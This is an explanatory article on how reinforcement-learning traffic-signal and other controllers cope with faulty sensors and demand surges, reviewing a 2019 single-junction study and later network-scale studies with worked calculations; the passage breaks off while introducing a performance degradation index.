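# Fault tolerance of learning agents to sensor malfunction and sudden demand spikes, and how to test it

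## Learned controllers, faulty sensors and demand surges: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Engineers have used it, mostly in simulation, to make controllers for traffic signals, heating and cooling systems, cloud servers, walking robots and vehicles. Such a controller relies on accurate sensor readings and on a load of cars, requests or orders similar to the one in its training. But sensors break, and load sometimes jumps within minutes. Whether the controller still acts sensibly then depends partly on how it was trained and partly on the mathematics of feedback and queues, which applies to any controller.

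### Training in a simulator

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the process as a loop. An *agent*, here the controller, picks an action. The *environment*, say a road junction, changes in response and sends back an observation, and the agent picks again. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. Each action also earns a *reward*, a number that the designers chose to express what they want. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

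G = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent looks. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about twenty steps.

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained such a controller for one four-way junction. Every ten seconds it chose which of four groups of traffic movements got the green light. Its inputs were the longest queue in each group and the time since that group last had green, and its reward was based on the change in the squared queue lengths. Training lasted at most 80 *episodes*, which are single runs from a fresh start to a fixed end, and each covered four simulated hours. At first the controller chose at random half the time, to find out what each choice does, and this share fell to a tenth over the first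 thousand steps. No city would allow such random choices on a real street, which is a major reason to use simulators.

Real traffic has no natural end, so the designer chooses how long an episode lasts. After training, engineers commonly switch off the learning and install the result as a *frozen policy*, which can respond to a broken sensor only with what it learned in the simulator.

### True state and observation

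The *state* is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next, such as the position and speed of every car near the junction. The *observation* is what the sensors report. The standard model of the gap between them is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, use, one step of it reads:

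s(t+1) ~ P( · | s(t), a(t)),  o(t+1) ~ O( · | s(t+1), a(t)),  a(t+1) ~ π( · | h(t+1))

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". P produces the next state from the present state s and the action a. O produces the observation o from that new state. The policy π then chooses an action based on the history h of recent observations and actions, without access to s.

A *sensor fault* is any departure of a reading from the truth. In the formula, it changes O but not P, because the fault affects the report about the cars and not the cars themselves. A *demand surge* is a sudden rise in the load that the controller must serve. More cars arrive, which changes P, but the sensors still report them correctly, so O stays the same. In both cases, a policy trained on one pair of P and O has to run with another.

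The history matters because a single observation is often ambiguous. A reading of zero cars can mean an empty lane or a dead detector, but if the reading was thirty ten seconds earlier, the detector is almost certainly dead. *MEMBOT* (2025), a study of robots with intermittent sensing, cites several earlier works in which policies without memory proved inadequate. Jeen and colleagues added noise to the observations of simulated walking bodies, or set them to zero with probability 0.2, and found that policies with memory did better than those without. If each blank is independent of the last, this test is milder than a dead detector in one respect, because the chance of ten blanks in a row is about one in ten million, while a dead detector can produce thousands in a row.

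### Kinds of sensor fault

In the table, x(t) is the true value, o(t) the reading, and τ the moment at which the fault begins.

| Fault | Reading while the fault lasts | At a road junction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | o(t) = no value | A cable breaks |
| Zero | o(t) = 0 | Software fills the gap with a zero |
| Stuck | o(t) = x(τ) | The queue reads 12 cars all morning |
| Bias | o(t) = x(t) + b | The count is always three cars too high |
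| Drift | o(t) = x(t) + k(t − τ) | The error grows by one car a week |
| Noise | o(t) = x(t) + ε(t), with ε random | The count jumps about the true value |
| Delay | o(t) = x(t − d) | The reading is a minute old |

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but wrong. A shutdown is easier to notice, unless later software replaces the missing reading with a zero. A stuck value can lie outside the normal range, but if it lies inside, no single reading reveals it. The fault types in the table also overlap. According to *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a bias can be left over from an earlier drift. *Fault Matters* (2019) adds a gain fault, in which the reading is the true value multiplied by a wrong factor. A counter that misses one car in five is off by two when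 ten cars are waiting and by twenty when a hundred are, so a fault that hardly matters on a normal day becomes serious in a surge.

The duration of a sensor fault matters as well as its form. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) divides faults into permanent, intermittent and transient ones. Rodrigues and Azevedo made their simulated sensors fail in bursts.

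Which sensor fault does the most damage depends on the task. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) tested forecasting models on four real datasets, corrupting the input history in eight ways. Distorted values, above all noise, did the most damage to forecasts of air pollution in Beijing and of a wind turbine's output. Missing and stuck readings did the most damage to forecasts of freeway traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. Good performance under noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a stuck sensor.

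### A fault inside a feedback loop

Windmann and colleagues corrupted the inputs while keeping the quantity to forecast fixed, and they left feedback effects out of their scores. This is reasonable for a forecaster, because a wrong reading can make the forecast wrong but doesn't change the next hour's traffic. A controller, however, acts on the wrong reading, and its action changes the next state.

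Suppose the detector on the eastern approach to a junction fails and reports zero cars for six minutes, while ten cars a minute arrive there. The policy gives the green light to the other roads because its inputs show no cars waiting in the east. When the detector recovers, it correctly reports a queue of 60 cars. If queues in training never passed 30, this reading is outside the range the policy was trained on, and the policy may keep choosing badly after the fault has ended.

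*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this effect for a related problem, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the program would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. But one mistake can lead to situations the expert never met, where the program may make more mistakes, so the upper bound on the average number is T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

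This is a worst case, though some problems do reach it. The bound falls to uTε if the error rate ε holds in the situations that the copy itself brings about, and if the expert, taking over after any single mistake, could recover at an extra cost of at most u. The theorem is about copying errors, not broken sensors, but the same mechanism applies to both. For example, u is small for a junction with spare capacity, which clears a neglected queue in a few minutes, but large for a walking robot that has fallen down the stairs.

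Feedback can also correct errors. A thermostat compensates for an open window without any information about the window. But it corrects the sensor's reading rather than the temperature itself. If the sensor has a constant bias b and the controller holds the reading at a target r, the true temperature settles at r − b. With a sensor that reads two degrees high and a target of 21 degrees, the room stays at 19 while the log shows 21. A test of a controller with a faulty sensor therefore has to score it on the true state, which is available in a simulator but may be missing from a building's own records.

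### How long a surge lasts

Suppose a system can serve 100 units a minute and normally receives 80, but for ten minutes it receives 140. The backlog grows by 40 units a minute and reaches 400. When arrivals drop back to 80, the system has 20 units a minute to spare, so the backlog takes another 400/20 = 20 minutes to clear.

The total harm is the average backlog multiplied by how long it lasts. The backlog averages 200 units during the ten-minute surge and 200 for the twenty minutes afterwards, giving 2,000 and 4,000 unit-minutes of waiting. Two thirds of the waiting therefore happens after demand has returned to normal, and a test that stops when the surge ends misses this. Such a test also makes the system look better than it is in other ways. Throughput stays at its maximum of 100 units a minute throughout the test. If the system serves units in order of arrival, and the test logs waiting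 times only for units already served, the longest recorded wait is just under three minutes, although the last unit to arrive in the surge will wait four.

In general:

recovery time = surge length × (surge arrivals − capacity) / (capacity − normal arrivals)

The clearing time depends mostly on the spare capacity in the denominator. With normal arrivals of 95 a minute instead of 80, the same backlog of 400 takes 80 minutes to clear. A drop in capacity also slows recovery. If arrivals are 80 a minute and the controller handles long queues so poorly that it serves only 90, the backlog takes 40 minutes to clear, and if it serves only 80, the backlog never clears. The example assumes a fixed service rate, but a learned controller's capacity depends on its own choices, and during a surge it makes those choices at backlogs it may never have encountered.

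Training, like testing, can miss the recovery period if an episode ends too early or the discount factor is too low. For a controller that decides every ten seconds with γ = 0.95, a delay twenty minutes ahead is 120 steps away, so its weight in the return is only 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.002.

### Robustness, fault tolerance and generalisation

People use the word "robustness" loosely. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) collect meanings from several fields. In computer science it means reliable performance under atypical conditions, in control theory it means insensitivity to changed parameters, and in reinforcement learning it means coping with an uncertain environment. Their own definition for traffic signals covers demand changes, incidents, sensor failures and adaptation to unpredictable scenarios. This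 is a fair description of what a city wants, but nobody could test it as it stands because it sets no limit on the scenarios.

*Robustness* is used here in a narrow sense, to mean how little performance falls under a stated set of disturbances. For example, suppose the mean delay under a signal controller is 50 seconds per car with clean readings and 60 seconds with any one detector stuck. Delay has risen by 20 per cent, but this result applies only to single stuck detectors. The disturbances can be random faults, or an adversary can pick the most damaging fault from the set.

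Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, take a finished policy and compute the largest change in O under which its expected return stays above a threshold. Getting a single number is attractive, but the method needs P and O written out in full. It has run on problems with tens of thousands of states, whereas a junction with four queues of up to fifty cars has 51⁴, or about 6.8 million. The usual substitute for controllers of realistic size is *fault injection*, which means corrupting readings or load on purpose and recording how the system responds.

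A system can lose little performance under a fault and still perform poorly. In the traffic data of Windmann and colleagues, the error of a forecaster that merely repeats the previous day's values rose by only 21 per cent under the worst fault, but its error on clean data was 1.27, against 0.45 for the best model. Similarly, a traffic signal on a fixed timetable loses no performance when detectors fail because it doesn't use them.

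*Fault tolerance* is the ability to keep providing acceptable service while a component is broken, and to recover afterwards. The idea comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, distinguishes a fault (the broken detector) from the error it causes (a false zero in the controller's memory) and from a failure (service that no longer meets its specification). Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, a false zero at three in the morning does no harm if the lane is empty.

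Suppose the junction loses a detector and switches to a *fallback*, a simpler controller that takes over when the learned policy cannot be trusted. Mean delay rises from 50 to 80 seconds, which is below the city's limit of 90, and returns to 50 within 15 minutes of the repair. The system tolerated the fault because delay stayed within the limit, although a 60 per cent increase in delay is poor robustness.

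*Generalisation* is how well a controller performs in new conditions when nothing is broken, for example when a traffic controller trained on weekday mornings has to run on a Saturday afternoon. For changes in an environment's dynamics, Jeen and colleagues measure generalisation by average performance on conditions held back from training, and robustness by the worst performance among conditions the agent trained on. A controller can perform well on average over many Saturdays and still have gridlock on one of them.

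### Outside the training data

A simulator delivers perfect readings unless someone programs it to do otherwise, and Nguyen and colleagues note that studies of learned traffic signals frequently assume stable traffic. A difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*. A neural network does not signal this shift by default, since it turns any list of numbers into an action, familiar or not. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that controllers performed worse and far less predictably during surges or sensor failures if they had not trained on them. Including rare events in training does not fully solve the problem, because surges that fill 1 per cent of simulated time supply only about 1 per cent of the experience, and a policy that handles them badly can still achieve an excellent average return.

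A surge tends to produce unusual numbers. A simple range check would flag a backlog of 400 if the backlog never exceeded 50 in training. A false zero passes the same check because zero is among the most common readings. But training never included the combination of an empty lane and full neighbouring lanes at half past eight on a weekday.

Faults and surges may also occur together. Rodrigues and Azevedo list weather, blocked camera views, lost communications and poor maintenance among the causes of sensor failure, and some of these coincide with heavy demand. A storm can obscure camera views and lead more people to drive, and a long queue of lorries hides the cars behind it. For hardware alone, engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one event disables several components, or a component and its backup.

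Sensor faults and demand surges overlap much more often if one makes the other more likely. Suppose each occurs 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they overlap 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. If sensors are faulty during half of all surge time, the overlap is 0.5 per cent, or about 44 hours a year. A test plan that tries each disturbance separately covers none of those hours.

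## One road intersection: the 2019 test of sensor failures and demand surges

Rodrigues and Azevedo presented their traffic signal study at a transport conference in Auckland in October 2019. They exposed one type of controller, at one simulated junction, to both faulty sensors and demand surges. They concluded that learned controllers need to be trained on surges, incidents and sensor failures, and that controllers trained this way can be robust. They published enough numbers for a reader to check this conclusion, and the numbers support the need for such training better than they support the claim of robustness.

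### The junction and its controller

The junction is simulated in Aimsun, a traffic simulator that models every driver separately. It has four approaches with four lanes each. Rodrigues and Azevedo based its traffic on detector records from a real junction with the same layout, covering 7 to 11 on an undisturbed weekday morning. About 1,170 vehicles arrive in an average half hour.

The four groups of movements that share a green light are the signal's *phases*. The controller's queue input for phase p is

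s_p(t) = max q_l(t), over all lanes l in phase p,

where q_l is the number of cars waiting in lane l. With the time since each phase last had green, the controller's whole picture of the junction consists of eight numbers.

The authors tried two sets of actions. Under *phase selection*, the controller picks the phase for the next green every ten seconds, and each change of phase requires three seconds of yellow. Under *time extension*, the phases keep a fixed order, and once per cycle the controller can add five seconds to one green, remove five seconds, or change nothing. Time extension performed badly with every tuning the authors tried. On an ordinary morning, traffic was slower under it than under *actuated control*, in which simple rules extend or end a green light when detectors sense vehicles. The authors tested sensor failures only with phase selection, so "the learned controller"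 below means that version.

The learning method is a form of Q-learning. A neural network with two hidden layers estimates the total future reward of giving each phase a green light now, and the controller picks the phase with the highest estimate.

The reward is odd as printed. Write Φ(t) for the sum of the four squared queue lengths s_p(t)². The formula in the paper is Φ(t) − Φ(t−1), which is positive when queues grow, so a controller that maximised it would create congestion. The trained controllers did the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint. With the sign reversed, and with the discount factor γ from the previous section, the return is

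G = Φ(0) − (1 − γ) [Φ(1) + γ Φ(2) + γ² Φ(3) + …]

The controller cannot change the starting queues Φ(0), so it maximises G by keeping the later squared queues small. Squaring makes one queue of 20 cars count for 400 and two queues of 10 count for 200 in total, which discourages the controller from letting a long queue build on one road to keep the others short.

Rodrigues and Azevedo ran each experiment ten times and report the mean and standard deviation. Their tables give travel time in seconds, but an axis label gives it in seconds per kilometre. The label is probably right, because travel time exceeds delay by about 66.7 in every row, and 66.7 seconds per kilometre corresponds to 54 km/h, a plausible speed on an empty city road. Percentage comparisons are the same in either unit.

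### How the simulated sensors failed

Real detectors tend to stay broken for a while, so Rodrigues and Azevedo gave each simulated sensor two states, working and failed. In the first scenario, Failure A, a working sensor fails with probability p = 0.01 at each step, and a failed one recovers with probability r = 0.05.

Let f be the long-run share of time for which a sensor is down. Over a long period a sensor must fail as often as it recovers, so

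(1 − f) p = f r, and therefore f = p / (p + r) = 0.01 / 0.06 = 1/6.

An outage lasts more than n steps with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities from n = 0 gives the mean length, 1/r, which is 20 steps. The paper doesn't state outright that a step is one ten-second decision, but if it is, the mean outage lasts a little over three minutes.

In the second scenario, Failure B, both probabilities are one tenth as large. Sensors are still down one sixth of the time, but the average outage lasts 200 steps, or about 33 minutes. In Failure C, one sensor or group of sensors reads zero for two hours in the middle of each four-hour episode.

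Each scenario has a mild version, in which individual lane sensors fail, and a severe version, in which the whole queue input for a phase fails, as if all its detectors had failed at once. In the severe versions of Failures A and B, the four queue inputs fail independently, so all four are correct only (5/6)⁴ = 48 per cent of the time, and the controller receives at least one false zero for more than half of the morning.

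One sixth lies between the shares of faulty sensors reported for two real road networks, and maintenance makes a large difference to that share. Illinois's transport department maintained more than 18,000 loop detectors in Chicago and monitored each one. It reported that at most 5 per cent were out of action at any time, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006). Rajagopal and Varaiya's *Evaluating the Health of California's Loop Sensor Network* reports that only 60 per cent of the sensor network on California's freeways gave reliable measurements on a typical day in 2005.

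The outage lengths are less realistic. A cut cable stays out of service until a technician repairs it, but even in Failure B fewer than one outage in a thousand lasts four hours. The failures are also independent. The handbook describes electronics units that serve two or four detector channels, and one power fault in such a unit could disable all of them. The severe version simulates this for a single phase, but Failures A and B disable detectors on several phases at once only by chance.

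### What a zero can mean

Rodrigues and Azevedo assumed that a failed sensor reports a queue of zero, just as a working sensor does for an empty lane. Their network has no memory, so it cannot use earlier readings to distinguish a failed sensor from an empty lane.

The time since green can help. The signal's own clock supplies it, so it stays correct when detectors fail. Suppose that cars arrive for a phase at random, five a minute on average, and that the last green emptied the queue. Ten seconds later, the chance that no car has arrived is 43 per cent, so a zero is unsurprising. With sensors down one sixth of the time, the probability that the zero is false is

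(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × 0.43) ≈ 0.32.

After a minute, the chance of no arrivals falls to 0.7 per cent, and the same calculation gives 0.97. A sensible controller would therefore trust a reading of zero just after green but not a minute later.

Training with perfect sensors does not teach a policy this rule, because every zero in that training is true. A policy trained with faults can learn it, but the rule depends on how common the faults were. If sensors were down only 1 per cent of the time, the zero after a minute would be false with probability 0.60 instead of 0.97.

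The second protection is to take the maximum over lanes. Suppose a phase serves three lanes with queues of 12, 10 and 4. If the first sensor fails, the input drops from 12 to 10, which hardly matters. The input drops to zero only if all three sensors are down, which happens one time in 216 if they fail independently. But the maximum gives no protection against readings that are too high. If the third sensor sticks at 40, the input is at least 40 until someone repairs that sensor, even if the other two work.

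None of the study's scenarios includes a reading that is too high, though real detectors produce them. According to the Federal Highway Administration, some units fail "on" when they lose power, which registers a constant call for green, and others fail "off". It considers the constant call safer at a junction. Some early units sent no call when the loop broke, so the signal skipped that phase, but newer ones send a continuous call. An actuated signal then runs that green to its maximum length, which wastes time but still serves waiting drivers. A learned controller that estimates queues from the same detector might treat the constant call as a permanent queue, and the 2019 experiments did not test how it would respond.

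The third protection is *dropout*, a standard technique that switches off a random subset of the network's internal units at each training step. According to the authors, the network then cannot rely on any single combination of units, so it learns several ways to reach a decision from different inputs. A false zero spoils only some of these. Their experiments measure how much dropout helps but do not show whether it helps for this reason.

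### Travel times with failed sensors

Without faults, mean travel time was 202 seconds under the learned controller, 300 under actuated control and 341 under fixed timing, which follows an optimised timetable and does not respond to traffic. The next table gives the learned controller's mean travel times with faults, in seconds.

| Scenario | Single lanes fail, no dropout | Single lanes fail, dropout | Whole phases fail, no dropout | Whole phases fail, dropout |
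|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A (outages of 20 steps) | 315 | 222 | 355 | 286 |
| Failure B (outages of 200 steps) | 259 | 233 | 437 | 281 |
| Failure C (one outage of two hours) | 223 | 215 | 241 | 234 |

Dropout helped in every case. Its effect was small in Failure C, where only one lane or phase was wrong, and largest when whole phases failed for long periods, saving 156 seconds. Taking the maximum over lanes also helped, since single-lane failures always did less damage than failures of whole phases. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the maximum, because losing a whole phase removes more information than losing one lane.

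The learned controller beat both conventional controllers in every failure scenario only when it used dropout, although Rodrigues and Azevedo state the result without that condition. Without dropout, it was slower than actuated control in three of the six cases and slower than the fixed timetable in two. In the worst case it took 437 seconds, 28 per cent longer than the fixed timetable, which uses no detectors.

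They also write that performance "degrades slightly" under failures. That fairly describes Failure C with one dead lane, where travel time rose by 6 per cent. But when whole phases failed in short bursts, travel time rose by 42 per cent even with dropout, and delay, the time beyond what the journey would take on an empty road, rose by 62 per cent. This is poor robustness, although traffic still moved faster than under the rival controllers.

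The learned controller's lead was also small in some tests. With dropout and long outages of whole phases, it was 20 seconds faster than actuated control, with a standard error of about ten. Its standard deviation across runs was 31 seconds, so if the runs followed a normal distribution, roughly one in four would be slower than the actuated average. Making outages ten times as long barely changed the mean (286 and 281 seconds) but more than doubled the spread. One reason is probably that a sensor has about twelve short outages in a four-hour episode but only one or two long ones, so chance affects the results more when outages are long.

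When single lanes failed and the network had no dropout, short outages did more damage than long ones (315 seconds against 259), the reverse of the pattern for whole phases. This result is hard to explain, and the paper doesn't discuss it, but it is a reason not to assume that longer outages are always the harder test.

### Travel times under surges

The demand tests involve an imaginary venue just north of the junction. Before an event, northbound traffic doubles for two hours. After the event, traffic from the north rises to 2.5 times its normal level for two hours. In a third scenario, demand is 30 per cent lower throughout. There are also two simulated road incidents: in Incident A, a closure stops all traffic from the east for two hours, and in Incident B, an obstruction blocks 50 metres of the left-most lanes on that road.

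| Scenario | Fixed timing | Actuated | Learned | Lead over actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 341 | 300 | 202 | 33% |
| Low demand | 220 | 171 | 168 | 2% |
| Before event | 380 | 304 | 238 | 22% |
| After event | 414 | 319 | 306 | 4% |
| Incident A | 311 | 227 | 197 | 13% |
| Incident B | 402 | 324 | 258 | 20% |

The 2.5-fold surge on the northern approach after the event adds only 32 per cent to the traffic at the whole junction, because that approach normally carries about a fifth of the cars. The traffic before the event adds almost as much, 33 per cent, but the learned controller coped with it far better, probably because those extra cars arrive on three approaches instead of all queuing on one.

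Heavy demand partly explains why the lead shrank from 33 per cent to 4. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* that when demand goes well beyond capacity, most greens run to their maximum length, so learned and actuated controllers both start to resemble a fixed timetable. At very low demand, the minimum green times leave little to decide. A clever controller therefore has most to gain between these extremes. This doesn't fully explain the 2019 pattern, because fixed timing was still 94 seconds slower than actuated control after the event, so the choice of controller still made a difference.

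Whatever the cause, the learned controller performed best on the ordinary morning. A city that bought it because of the 33 per cent figure would get a much smaller benefit when the stadium emptied, which is when drivers would notice most.

### Policies without the relevant training

All the travel times above come from controllers tested in the same scenario they were trained in. Rodrigues and Azevedo also tested controllers trained on the ordinary morning in three disturbed scenarios: the traffic after an event, Incident B, and Failure A. They show these results as curves and give no table.

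Controllers without the relevant experience did worse, and far less predictably, than controllers with it. Some runs in the demand surge were extremely slow, and in the worst cases during the incident, travel time almost tripled. The authors describe the controllers as sensitive to even small changes in the inputs when sensors fail.

The authors trained a controller on the ordinary morning for 40 episodes, then continued its training on the surge after the event. Within a couple of episodes, it performed about as well as a controller trained on the surge from the start. Such quick retraining is useful to an engineer who has a simulator and knows when events are scheduled. It would not help a controller that first encountered a surge in real traffic, because two episodes cover eight hours of traffic and the surge lasts only two hours.

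### How far the conclusion reaches

The 2019 study averaged scores over the last ten episodes of training. This is more careful than reporting the best moment of a training run, a practice that Nguyen and colleagues, including both of the 2019 authors, later criticised. But by then the controller had practised the same scenario for dozens of episodes, and it was still learning. For controllers with fault training, the study doesn't test how a *frozen policy*, one that no longer learns, handles a fault it has never met.

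How much this matters depends on the scenario. In Failures A and B, the outages occur at random, so their details differ between episodes, but the failure rate, the average length and the false zero reading stay the same. The surges begin at the same hour and on the same road each time. If Failure C also disables the same sensor in every episode, which the paper leaves unclear, the controller can learn to discount that input. Nobody trained a controller on short outages and tested it on long ones, or trained it on false zeros and tested it on stuck readings.

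Scoring the learned controller during training may also have slightly understated its performance. Its share of random actions falls to a tenth early in training, and the description mentions no further reduction. If the final episodes still included random actions, a frozen policy might do slightly better in the scenario it trained on than the tables show.

The bigger gap is that each scenario had its own controller, so the 202-second average with perfect sensors and the 281-second average with long outages come from different policies. A junction needs one policy for every day, and the study doesn't report how a policy trained with faults would perform when all its sensors work. It might be slower, because a policy that doesn't always treat a zero reading as an empty road will sometimes give green to an empty road.

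Incident A and the severe version of Failure C produce much the same readings but require opposite responses. In Incident A, the lanes from the east read zero for two hours because the road is closed, so they should get no green. In the severe version of Failure C, a phase reads zero for two hours because its detectors have failed, so it should still get regular green. Controllers that trained separately on the two scenarios never had to tell them apart.

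Telling them apart requires information from another source. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tests detectors that miss some vehicles. A controller that relied only on queue counts performed markedly worse under these conditions, while one that also used data from connected vehicles was much less affected. Another recent method, *MDRC* (2026), reconstructs corrupted readings before they reach the controller, but only after something else has detected the corruption.

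The comparison favours actuated control, which had perfect sensors while the learned controller had faulty ones, as Rodrigues and Azevedo stress. When a detector stops registering vehicles, the usual temporary remedy is to give its phase the maximum green in every cycle, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that this can raise delay at the junction by 50 per cent or more. With a 50 per cent increase here, actuated control would take about 417 seconds, far longer than the learned controller with dropout took in any failure scenario. This is only an estimate; the study could have measured the effect by giving both controllers the same broken detectors.

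However, the authors tuned the learned controller and optimised the fixed timetable, but ran the actuated controller with the simulator's default settings. Part of the 33 per cent lead may therefore come from this difference in tuning. Kwesiga and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising actuated control separately for each demand pattern. The fixed timetable gives the cleanest comparison under sensor faults because it was optimised and uses no detectors. With dropout, the learned controller beat it in all six failure cases.

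The study also tested sensor failures only under ordinary demand and surges only with perfect sensors, so its tables don't cover a dead detector on the northern approach as the stadium empties. That case could be severe, because the detector's false reading of zero would hide the longest queue at the junction.

Later summaries have sometimes overstated the result. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) says the 2019 authors showed that training with sensor failures can make a controller quite robust to both sensor failures and demand surges. The 2019 authors never tested whether training on one disturbance helps with the other. Even training on a single kind of disturbance doesn't reliably help with new examples of it, as Nguyen and colleagues found for road incidents. Sensor failures have had less attention. In 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues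 tested their trained controllers on unfamiliar demand and left faulty sensors to future work.

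## Larger road networks and unfamiliar traffic: later studies

The 2019 experiments at one junction suggest that engineers should train a controller on the disruptions it will have to handle. Later studies tested this idea on larger road networks and in traffic that was not part of the controllers' training. Such training worked well at a single junction with perfect sensors, when only the pattern of demand changed. When stopped vehicles blocked lanes, it helped about as often as it hurt. In a 2026 benchmark of failed detectors, training on a wide mix of faulty readings could do more harm than good.

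### Clean training, missing readings

In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Tianyu Shi and colleagues trained their controllers without disruptions, using perfect data and ordinary demand. Training lasted 60 episodes, on randomly generated road networks of two to ten junctions. The controllers then ran, without further training, on simulated parts of Manhattan (75 traffic lights) and Luxembourg (22).

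The same neural network has to work at junctions of any shape, so the software represents the roads as a graph, with a node for every car, lane, signal and connection between lanes. The neural network passes information between neighbouring nodes. Once a second, each signal either keeps its current phase or moves on to the next.

Shi and colleagues assumed that a reliable roadside detector always reports which lane each car is in. Only a car's speed and exact position can go missing, and the software replaces them with zeros. A moving car with a recorded speed of zero looks like a standing one, so this fault tends to exaggerate queues, whereas the false zeros in the 2019 study hid them. The fault is milder than a dead lane detector because the controller still has a correct count of the cars in every lane, even with 60 per cent of readings missing.

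The proposed controller, RGLight, combines two ways of valuing an action. Ordinary Q-learning, which the 2019 controller also used, estimates one number per action: the average return that follows it. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole spread of possible returns. RGLight's distributional network takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the matching quantile Z of the return. With τ = 0.1, for example, it outputs a value that the return should fall below one time in ten. Averaging over random values of τ gives a single number again:

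Q_dist(s, a) = E[ Z_τ(s, a) ], with τ uniform between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues trained the two networks separately and combined them only when choosing actions. For each network, they convert the values into weights that add up to one:

w(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/5) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/5),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. They then take a weighted average,

w_RGLight = 0.6 w_ordinary + 0.4 w_dist,

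and the signal carries out the action with the largest result.

Suppose the ordinary network estimates a value of −40 for keeping the current green and −45 for switching, while the distributional network estimates −52 and −42. The weights for keeping the green are then 0.73 and 0.12, and their weighted average is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.49. This is below 0.5, so the signal switches. The distributional network determines the choice despite its smaller share because its two values are further apart.

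Averaging over τ discards the spread of returns, so RGLight makes this decision without considering how bad the worst case could be. It more likely succeeds because its two networks have different weaknesses. On a small grid with 1,800 cars an hour, the ordinary network switched each signal about every nine seconds, which led to gridlock. The distributional network switched about every 33 seconds and held up busy roads while quieter ones had a green light. RGLight switched about every 17 seconds and did best.

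The next table shows total travel time as a percentage of the total under fixed timing in the same city. IGRL is an earlier method that uses only an ordinary value network. GNN-TSC is a variant of IGRL that represents lanes but not individual cars.

| Controller | Manhattan, 20% missing | 40% | 60% | Luxembourg, 20% missing | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-TSC | 52 | 68 | 72 | 86 | 105 | 116 |
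| IGRL | 52 | 62 | 67 | 85 | 95 | 110 |
| RGLight | 51 | 55 | 58 | 75 | 86 | 92 |

In Luxembourg, with 60 per cent of readings missing, GNN-TSC and IGRL were slower than a timetable that uses no sensors, while RGLight was still 8 per cent faster. In Manhattan, all three were still much faster than the timetable. IGRL's travel time grew by 30 per cent in both cities as missing readings rose from 20 to 60 per cent, but it fell behind the timetable only in Luxembourg because its lead there was small to begin with. To predict whether a fault will make a learned controller worse than the old timetable, a city therefore needs to know how much faster the controller is before the fault and how much the fault slows it down.

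The tables for the two cities start at 20 per cent of readings missing, so they don't show how much performance falls from perfect data. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a version of RGLight on missing readings. They showed that a well-designed controller can tolerate this mild fault without being trained on it, but such training might have helped further.

They also doubled demand on a synthetic network that the controllers had not trained on. One controller was a hand-written rule, which they call greedy, that switches to the next phase when the incoming lanes hold more stopped cars than moving ones. In normal traffic, total travel time under this rule was 43 per cent lower than under fixed timing. With demand doubled, it was 9 per cent higher than under fixed timing, the worst result of the six controllers tested. A likely reason is that most cars are standing in heavy traffic, so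 the rule calls for a switch almost all the time and wastes green time on changes. Choosing a simple rule as a comparator or fallback because it performs well on ordinary days could therefore be a serious mistake.

RGLight had the lowest total under doubled demand, 64 per cent below fixed timing. Its total still rose tenfold, and doubling the number of cars accounts for at most a twofold rise. The totals include only cars that finished their trips, so a controller that leaves many cars stuck looks better than it is. Demand was high from the start of each run, so the test covers unusually heavy traffic but not a sudden jump.

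### Blocked lanes

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated blocked roads while keeping the sensor readings correct. They used a simulation framework called T-REX, which places stopped vehicles across one or more lanes of a random road for a random time, about 34 minutes on average. Some drivers learn of the blockage from the radio, road signs or their phones and take another route. Those who drive past it slow to about 8 km/h. The simulated networks had 3 to 21 junctions and two blockages per hour, and the controllers were not told about the blockages.

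The main test compared three learning methods. IDQN gives each junction its own Q-learning network. MPLight uses one network for all junctions, and its main input is *pressure*, the queue entering a junction minus the queue on the roads leaving it. FMA2C adds regional managers that set goals for the controllers at individual junctions. Nguyen and colleagues trained each method once with incidents and once without, froze the policies, and tested each one in both conditions.

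To measure how much a policy loses in new conditions, they defined a performance degradation index:

PDI = (I_test − I_train) / I_train,

where I is mean travel time. An index of 0.2 means that trips took 20 per cent longer in the test than in training.

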